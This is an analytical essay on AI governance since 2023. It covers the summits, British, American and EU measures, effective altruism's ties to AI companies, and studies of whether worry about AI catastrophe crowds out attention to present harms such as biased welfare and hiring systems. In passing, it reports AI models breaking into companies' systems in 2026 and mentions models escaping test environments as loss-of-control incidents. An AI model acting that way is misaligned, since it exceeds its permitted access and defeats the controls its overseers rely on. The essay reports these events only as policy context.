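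Warnings from people with no stake in AI companies matter because self-interest can weaken a warning as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave that estimate at 10 per cent. If a scientist with no stake would warn 60 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, her warning should raise the estimate to 40 per cent. The company's self-interest makes its warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from Meta or Andreessen Horowitz.

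The calculation depends on the scientist being independent, and critics of effective altruism doubt that many of the movement's members are. Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote that the movement was helping to cause the danger and that its ideology had created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. In his November essay, Amodei partly concedes that pursuing safety can fuel a race. He thinks that Anthropic can improve the industry's behaviour most effectively by being at the front, but that this also speeds up the field.

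By late 2026 critics were making an almost opposite complaint, that the effective altruism movement took the danger seriously but was too close to the companies to stop them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants humanists to take over the work. This complaint makes sense only if there is something worth stopping, so it is hard to combine with the view that talk of extinction is marketing.

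Effective altruism does have ties to the companies that build AI. FTX, whose founder was the movement's most famous donor, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link. People who joined AI companies because they feared AI became rich from their shares, and some of that money goes to organisations that study or evaluate the same companies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a movement founded to help distant strangers increasingly pays its own members.

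Close ties to the AI companies haven't always stopped safety groups from opposing them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 and fought three of the industry's biggest companies over it, even though the Center had received millions of dollars from the movement's largest funder. A campaign against Anthropic would be a harder test. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the company's stock market listing to send billions of dollars to the movement. A charity hoping for a share of that money would be asking its donors to pay for a campaign against the source of their wealth.

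## Which AI risks have governments put first since 2023?

Governments decided which of AI companies' warnings to act on, whatever the companies' motives were, and official documents record most of those decisions. In 2023, British officials were unusually open about which risks they had left out and why.

### The Bletchley agenda

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government guide to the event, defines AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. The harm can be physical, psychological or economic, and can affect anyone from one person to the whole world. By that definition, a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty fraud score has a safety problem. But the organisers picked two kinds of risk for the summit: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

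The summit's organisers wrote that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Their examples included the OECD, the Council of Europe and Britain's own white paper on AI regulation. They wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative".

Nobody seriously disputes that the agenda was narrow. Whether it amounted to neglect depends on how well other initiatives handled the risks it left out, and their results are mixed. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. Britain signed it on the first day, and it binds every country that ratifies it. The white paper achieved less, because it asked existing regulators to apply five principles but gave them no new legal duty to do so. Britain still has no general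 AI law.

Four of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with risks. Three covered misuse, sudden jumps in ability, and loss of control, while the fourth covered crime, elections and global inequality. According to the chairs' summaries, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on loss of control thought current models posed no existential risk. It was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, but saw too little evidence to rule this out. The fourth group used stronger language, describing the societal risks of existing frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy".

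The organisers limited the event to about 100 participants. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that half of the industry group had headquarters in the US. Some well-known critics of the industry attended, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. So did Responsible AI UK, the research programme that Stilgoe was helping to lead. But most of the 46 were universities, think tanks and research institutes, and the list includes no trade unions. The public could ask the organisers questions on X and LinkedIn.

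Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners signed an open letter of protest to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The signatories included union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States, as well as Amnesty International and Liberty (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They objected to a closed event about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms they wanted on the agenda included being sacked by an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode, and predictive policing that doesn't work. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter although they were on the guest list, so the complaint was about more than being excluded from the summit.

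The letter is good evidence that people with a stake in the subject felt shut out, but weaker evidence of neglect. One of its organisers, the Open Rights Group, said public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale through automated decisions. If so, the harm was well under way before anyone planned a summit. Another organiser, Connected by Data, recruited a "People's Panel" of ordinary citizens that week.

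In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which was not binding, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias were "critically important" and urgent to address. They also agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This breadth pleasantly surprised Stilgoe. But all the specific plans, which come at the end, concern frontier AI: building a shared scientific understanding of its risks, testing models, and developing policies to match. On bias and privacy, the governments mostly welcomed work that others were doing.

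The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the focus on the abilities of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. At the summit, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

### What the money can show

In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and £31 million for Responsible AI UK. Comparing the two sums is a poor guide to which risks it put first, because the larger wasn't all for safety and the smaller wasn't all for present harms. When ministers announced the taskforce money that April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they also planned to invest in infrastructure and in AI for public services, and they talked a good deal about economic growth. UKRI, the public research funder, said in *£54m to develop secure AI that can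 help solve major challenges* that the Responsible AI UK consortium would study what responsible AI is, train people and advise policymakers. Nothing in either announcement suggests that one programme lost money to the other.

Later budgets are easier to compare. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years. Responsible AI UK's grant averages about £6 million a year over five years. This roughly tenfold gap suggests that ministers cared more about testing advanced models. However, the comparison leaves out the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforce laws that already apply to AI. Testing leading models also requires expensive computers and staff who could earn far more at AI companies. The gap also doesn't measure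 how well either budget matches the size of the problem.

Both programmes are small compared with what Britain spends on promoting AI. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, nearly seven times the institute's planned £240 million for the same period. If research on present harms is short of money, UKRI's AI budget is a more obvious source than the institute's.

### Washington and Brussels tried to cover both

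President Biden signed his executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. It set eight priorities. The first was safety and security, including risks from biotechnology and cyberattacks. Others included workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The order shows that a government could treat catastrophic risk as urgent while still addressing other risks.

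The section on public benefits in Biden's executive order is relevant to cases like the welfare agency's fraud score. Biden gave the health department 180 days to publish a plan for automated systems in the benefit programmes it oversees. The plan had to cover telling claimants that such a system was in use, checking regularly for unjust refusals, and letting people appeal to a human. The labour department had a year to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors.

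The two halves of the order differed in force. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government, whereas under much of the material on present harms, agencies only had to write plans and guidance. Biden only "encouraged" the regulators of mortgages and consumer lending to consider using their powers. Present harms seem to have been a lower priority, but the difference also had a legal reason. Congress had banned discrimination in housing and lending decades earlier, so officials could explain how those laws applied to software, while no comparable law covered a model that might help someone make a weapon.

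The European Union began from the opposite end. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted systems mainly by what people use them for:

1. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring and software that claims to read the emotions of employees or schoolchildren.
2. High-risk uses are legal but come with duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. They include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.
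3. Some other systems carry duties of openness. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine.
4. Most remaining uses face no new duties.

The welfare agency's system would be in the second tier. A companion chatbot would usually be in the third, although the Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

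European lawmakers added rules for frontier AI to the EU AI Act, a law about everyday uses of AI, and kept the rest of the law. The Act is the best counterexample to the idea that concern about catastrophe stops governments from acting on other risks.

### The turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Three days later, in an order available from the official archive govinfo, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

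The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave most of the agenda to public-interest AI, jobs, innovation and international governance. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement that covered inequality between countries, the concentration of the AI market, the future of work and the environmental cost of AI. These topics were much closer to the concerns in the Bletchley protest letter. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The British government thought the statement lacked practical detail on governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

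On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

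Ten days later the government told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). But the institute's founding plan, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), made societal impacts one of four priorities for testing, and its examples included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Sunak had also promised, as Computer Weekly reported, that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The government removed bias from the institute's remit, but the plan doesn't prove that staff had done much work on it, so Kyle may have been describing what they really spent their time on.

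The change of name narrowed the institute's remit but left catastrophic risk within it. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not ignore this.

Kyle offered the same defence as the Bletchley organisers, that others were dealing with bias. His main example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme paid out a little over £465,000, less than the institute's budget for three days. It funded four projects and ended in March 2025, within weeks of his letter.

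The funding produced useful research. One project generated nearly identical CVs under names associated with different sexes and ethnic groups, and had language models rank them. One model ranked women and Black candidates higher for a human resources job, and men and Asian candidates higher for a software engineering job. An employer who checked only for a bias that was the same across jobs could easily miss this pattern.

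Kyle's other example was the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems do what their sellers claim. The department had just split up the team responsible for that work. The team began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January, the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that its staff would move to other parts of the department. Some went to the Government Digital Service and others to a unit set up to promote AI. When an MP asked that October how many people still did this work, a minister replied that the department had "disbanded" the unit as a separate directorate and moved its functions into other teams (Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025)). He could give a figure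 only for early 2024, when the unit had about 33 full-time staff.

Spreading specialists through a department can put them closer to important decisions, but it also makes their work harder to track and easier to cut. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that the government then abolished the department in July 2026 and moved the AI minister to the Cabinet Office. The division of labour that officials described in 2023 was reasonable, but by 2026 it was hard to tell who in government was responsible for the other half of the work.

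### Did present harms gain when catastrophic risk lost favour?

If attention to catastrophic risks had been holding back work on present harms, that work should have increased when the attention faded. The year 2025 comes closest to a natural experiment on this, and the United States is the clearest case because the change there was abrupt.

Work on discrimination did not increase. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he ended its civil rights instructions as well as the reporting duties for large models. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the White House told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for testing leading models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons-making, so the government had partly returned to catastrophic risk within six months. In December Trump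 signed an order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

Some other present harms did get more government attention. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked seven companies how their companion chatbots affect children. Britain's new team on criminal misuse is another example, as is its plan, announced in February 2025, to outlaw AI tools designed to make sexual images of children.

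The critics' usual contrast between speculative future harms and real present ones does not predict which risks governments put first. Both countries gave priority to crime, sexual abuse and the protection of children, and little to discrimination. Biased hiring software was as real in 2025 as it had been in 2023, but ministers had become less willing to talk about it.

This counts against a simple version of the critics' claim, in which governments would pay more attention to present harms once they paid less to catastrophic risk. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the two compete for attention in ordinary times. The new American administration disliked regulation in general, and would probably have cut the civil rights work whatever anyone had said about extinction. Britain is not a clean test either, because catastrophic risk remained a priority there. If anything, the British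 case helps the critics a little, since the government presented dropping bias from its priorities as a way to concentrate on "the most serious risks".

The Paris summit also supports the critics' argument. Its hosts cared less about catastrophe, and the agenda broadened to jobs, inequality and the environment. But the broader agenda led only to a voluntary statement, which the United States, home to the most important AI companies, did not sign.

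### Catastrophic risk returns in 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes were people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power. For many of the governments there, the most pressing risk was that their citizens would benefit little from AI, a risk that had received little attention at Bletchley.

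The American government, meanwhile, was becoming much more interested in what the leading models could do. In June Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework to give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks will not treat a request as optional.

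The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409, apparently the same June order, for leaving out lending, hiring and health care, where researchers have documented algorithmic discrimination. It also cites a government finding that some facial recognition searches produced the most false matches for African American women, which could lead to false accusations. Biden's order had dealt with both discrimination and security risks, but the Foundation says the new order returned only to security.

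STS scholars would also object to the secrecy. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government was still withholding details of the framework in early November. Outsiders can't judge whether the government is testing for the right dangers if they don't know what it is testing for, though some secrecy is unavoidable when officials test whether a model can help build a weapon.

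On 29 September, after a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems, Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. In December, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

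The FTC took the main American action on consumer harm that autumn. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

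The FTC's inquiry uses an old power over unfair and deceptive practices, the kind of law that critics want governments to enforce more often. Yet some of the agency's questions concern incidents that safety researchers treat as warnings of loss of control. A company that misleads customers about its safeguards may be breaking consumer law, whether those safeguards were meant to protect a child's privacy or to keep a model inside its test environment. In this case, attention to frontier risks seems to have led to more consumer enforcement.

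Events in Europe support the critics more strongly. The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. The duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Lawmakers agreed to a delay. A company with a leading model therefore already has legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, while the welfare agency has more than another year before its fraud score must meet the Act's standards.

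The critics predicted roughly this order of priorities but not the reason for it, which had little to do with worry about superintelligence. The Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business. The high-risk rules apply to hospitals, banks, small software firms and others, far more organisations than the rules for general-purpose models cover, so far more people had a reason to ask for extra time.

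Britain put more emphasis on catastrophic risk at the end of the year. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The prime minister's office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before any British AI bill, so for now Britain has no statute to accompany its international proposal.

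Disclosure and independent checks could also help with ordinary harms if the final text applies them to systems like the welfare agency's. How much they help will depend largely on what counts as an incident. The definition will surely cover a model that escapes from a test environment, but it may not cover 20,000 wrongly stopped benefit payments.

The table covers the main measures since 2023. Most of the voluntary measures deal with frontier AI or broad aspirations, while the binding ones are more evenly divided.

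| Government or group | Date | Risks named | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Biden's order | October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, discrimination, fraud, job losses, privacy | Binding on agencies, with reporting duties for some companies; revoked January 2025 |
| 28 countries and the EU, Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI; also bias, privacy and disinformation | Voluntary |
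| European Union, AI Act | In force August 2024 | Threats to health, safety and rights, by use; systemic risk from general-purpose models | Binding; duties for high-risk uses postponed |
| Council of Europe, AI treaty | September 2024 | Threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify it |
| About 60 signatories, Paris statement | February 2025 | Inequality, market concentration, effects on work and the environment | Voluntary; not signed by Britain or the United States |
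| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute's new remit | February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, risks from models themselves; bias excluded | No power to block a release |
| United States, order on early access | June 2026 | Security risks from the most advanced models | Voluntary on paper; officials separately used export controls against Anthropic |
| United States and leading companies, White House Accord | September 2026 | Weak safety controls inside AI companies | Voluntary |
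| United States, FTC inquiry | Confirmed October 2026 | Possible harm to consumers, including from safety incidents and poor privacy | Binding, under existing law |
| United Kingdom, proposed Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Loss of human control, undisclosed risks and incidents | Not yet agreed |

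## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

The distraction hypothesis holds that efforts to address present harms lose something they would have had if people had paid less attention to existential risk. Critics who make this claim have had at least five different losses in mind. Government priorities shifted several times between 2023 and 2026, but the record of those shifts can't by itself show whether the hypothesis is right, because elections, budgets and lobbying could also have caused them.

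| What present harms might lose | What the loss would look like |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about biased decisions |
| News coverage | An editor runs a story about superintelligence instead of one about the welfare agency's fraud score |
| Research money | A funder that would have paid for work on discrimination pays for work on loss of control |
| Legislative time | A parliament debates a frontier AI bill and never reaches the bill on automated decisions |
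| A place in an agency's remit | A safety institute drops bias to concentrate on weapons |

Any of these could happen without the others. For example, after a newspaper has run stories about extinction for a month, its readers might worry about biased software as much as before, even though its only technology reporter has had no time to investigate it.

### Two models of attention

The most developed case for the hypothesis is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose. Public attention is also limited, and because people follow each other's attention, a whole debate can settle on one subject. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would take attention and money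 away from addressing surveillance, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but receives little government spending because it is unlikely and other problems are pressing.

Someone could accept that attention to catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms and still think the shift is justified. Whether it is depends largely on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some displacement would be sensible if a catastrophe were likely, just as a hospital postpones routine operations during an epidemic, but almost none would be if it were as unlikely as an asteroid strike.

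Limited attention also doesn't mean that present AI harms will be the subject that gets less of it. An hour of debate on superintelligence might replace an hour on hiring software or on fishing quotas. Richards and colleagues name climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among the subjects that could lose attention. They also concede that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety in general, which is the main idea behind the rival model.

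The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) compares two models in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. In the first, the social effects of AI get a fixed amount of attention, so any attention catastrophic risk gains is taken from present harms. In the second, alarm about catastrophe might persuade people that the social effects of AI matter, and total attention might grow enough for present harms to gain too. Häggström thinks only evidence can show which model is right.

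Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 20 of them on catastrophe and 80 on present harms. A scare then doubles the hours spent on catastrophe to 40. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 20 hours. If the total rises to 150, they gain 30, but their share still falls from 80 per cent to 73. A researcher would therefore find displacement by counting shares but a gain by counting hours. Testing whether the scare crowded out present harms requires knowing how many hours they would have received without it, which neither measure shows.

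The Noema essay also describes a conflict between remedies, which is easy to confuse with distraction. Restricting the open release of AI models might help contain a rogue system, but it might also protect monopolies and make AI harder to inspect. Unlike distraction, this conflict would remain even if everyone had unlimited time.

### What headlines do to public concern

The best test of the claim about public concern is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

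Participants in three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of accompanying text. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate risks, and another about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi first asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, a measure they call "capability". They later worried that participants were confusing how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

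The existential headlines raised people's capability rating for existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
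| May 2024 | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June 2024 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments is likely to produce some flukes.

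Only the fall in impact in May suggests distraction, and it just misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. It still deserves attention, because it looked like a clear effect before the adjustment. But the June experiment was larger, had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random, and found a slight rise. Working back from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 gives a probable range for the true effect in June, from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. That range is consistent with a small distraction effect but not a big one. The paper's title is a little too confident, but the text more carefully reports no consistent evidence that existential narratives distract.

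An earlier and much smaller experiment had similar results. Häggström attributes it to Friedrich (2023), and the forum post *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* summarises the results. Among 82 respondents, those who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about AI bias afterwards, and they gave more support to policies against it. Answering questions about bias first did not reduce concern about safety either. With so few respondents, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in concern. A commenter on the post added that some policies do conflict. For example, people worried about a race to build dangerous AI have sometimes wanted only a few companies in the field, which would concentrate power.

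These experiments are weak evidence about governments. Participants could rate every risk nine out of ten, but a minister who gives parliamentary time to one bill has to refuse it to another. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas officials hear about AI for years from lobbyists, scientists and each other. The control group read nothing, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a newspaper story about extinction takes space from other coverage. Existential risk can influence policy through public concern, and in these experiments attention to it did little to reduce concern about present harms, but ministers can change priorities without any change in what voters think. The experiments also predate the AI break-ins of 2026, which brought far more attention to catastrophic risk than five headlines could.

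Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for reasons other than the paper. He thought that attention to catastrophic risk had distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby governments from present harms. In his view, the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

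### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Häggström also cites a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp. Grunewald was annoyed that people on both sides asserted their views without looking at evidence. He examined what happened after spring 2023, when two open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google brought news coverage of extinction risk from AI.

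On policy, he gave most weight to Biden's order, because it dealt with present harms as well as catastrophic risks. American lawmakers had also introduced bipartisan bills that year on issues such as workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, although introducing a bill commits a politician to very little. He counted the Bletchley summit's agenda as some evidence that attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms.

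Grunewald then used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether searches about existential risk reduced searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations. He assumed that interest in each one, such as copyright, depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other factors unrelated to those that drive interest in existential risk. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

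For ten of the 14, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Of the other four, the effect was positive for searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, and negative for searches for copyright and "AI ethics". The negative effect on "AI ethics" was only about 0.1, but it does not fit Grunewald's claim about current harms, to which he named copyright as the only possible exception. However, total searches for both copyright and "AI ethics" grew by a standard deviation or more after existential risk became a major news story.

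Grunewald admits that the assumption about unrelated factors is the weak point. If a television debate featured both extinction and Bender, viewers would look up both, and the model would count the resulting searches for Bender as an effect of interest in existential risk. In the model's results, interest in existential risk also slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which is hard to explain except as noise.

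Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, with sudden jumps for Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. All three had publicly disputed the warnings about extinction, so some new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in the harms these critics study.

The grants are more persuasive evidence against crowding out. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Two months later the group's founder, Joy Buolamwini, said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention. The foundation also increased its annual funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, and in November ten American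 philanthropies announced over $200 million for work on current harms. Buolamwini was talking about the whole field, so the increase in her own group's funding doesn't refute her. Funders also take months to approve a grant and may have made some of these decisions before the alarm about catastrophic risk began. But critics who predicted an immediate collapse in funding were wrong.

### Which warnings make people act

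Polls show that most people worry about AI and want more regulation, but few of them act. The Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* describes a plan by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, to find out which AI harms would lead people to sign a petition or join a campaign.

In a randomised, preregistered trial reported in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then answered questions about their willingness to act. The trial ranked eleven harms on an index. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction came last with 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of readers who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger predicted action, but anxiety did not.

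*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk also performed worst, while jobs and children performed best. Social Change Lab's participants mentioned job losses first when asked what worried them, but reading about job losses only moderately moved them to act, so the two tests may have measured different things.

These results suggest that warnings about extinction rarely move people to act. If so, they can't be diverting many people from campaigns against biased software. Safety campaigners may be the ones who lose out, because they spend their limited money and airtime on the least effective message. But the ranking doesn't measure whether reading about extinction makes someone less willing to act on another harm.

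Participants who read about AI in warfare unexpectedly became more concerned about extinction than participants who read about extinction, which fits the rival model. The concrete danger seems to have made the remote one easier to believe, so attention to nearer harms may help people who worry about catastrophe.

### A quarrel between two camps

Häggström sees competition for attention, real or perceived, as the main source of hostility between AI ethics and AI safety. He cites Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and who had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström also gives examples of complaints about attention, including Stilgoe's 2024 essay in *Science*, which objected that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

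Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Safety researchers rarely objected to work on bias or privacy. He says he belongs mostly to the safety side himself. The imbalance also has an innocent explanation, since people complain about losing attention when they are losing it, and in 2023 existential risk was getting most of the headlines. By 2025 some safety advocates were complaining that association with the ethics camp had made "safety" a suspect word in Washington.

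Häggström adds accelerationists as a third camp alongside AI ethics and AI safety, and asks which two belong together. He would like ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, since both want companies to proceed with caution. But in a June 2023 public debate on whether existential risk is real, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued on the same side against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. The writer Émile Torres instead groups safety with accelerationism, because both grew out of the same futurist movements, and expects safety researchers to join the race once they believe they can control the result. Häggström once found this grouping absurd, but now grants that the heads of the leading companies endorse safety while racing ahead.

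Häggström is less convincing when he speculates about why ethicists dismiss existential risk, because anyone could speculate in the same way about why the safety side holds its views. He suggests that ethicists have repeated jokes about science fiction until they believe them, and that a politics built around privileged and marginalised groups has no place for a danger that kills everyone.

In 2024 he called the evidence on crowding out inconclusive. The book-chapter version, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings. Search trends and a survey of 82 people don't support a claim that strong, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have since strengthened part of the case.

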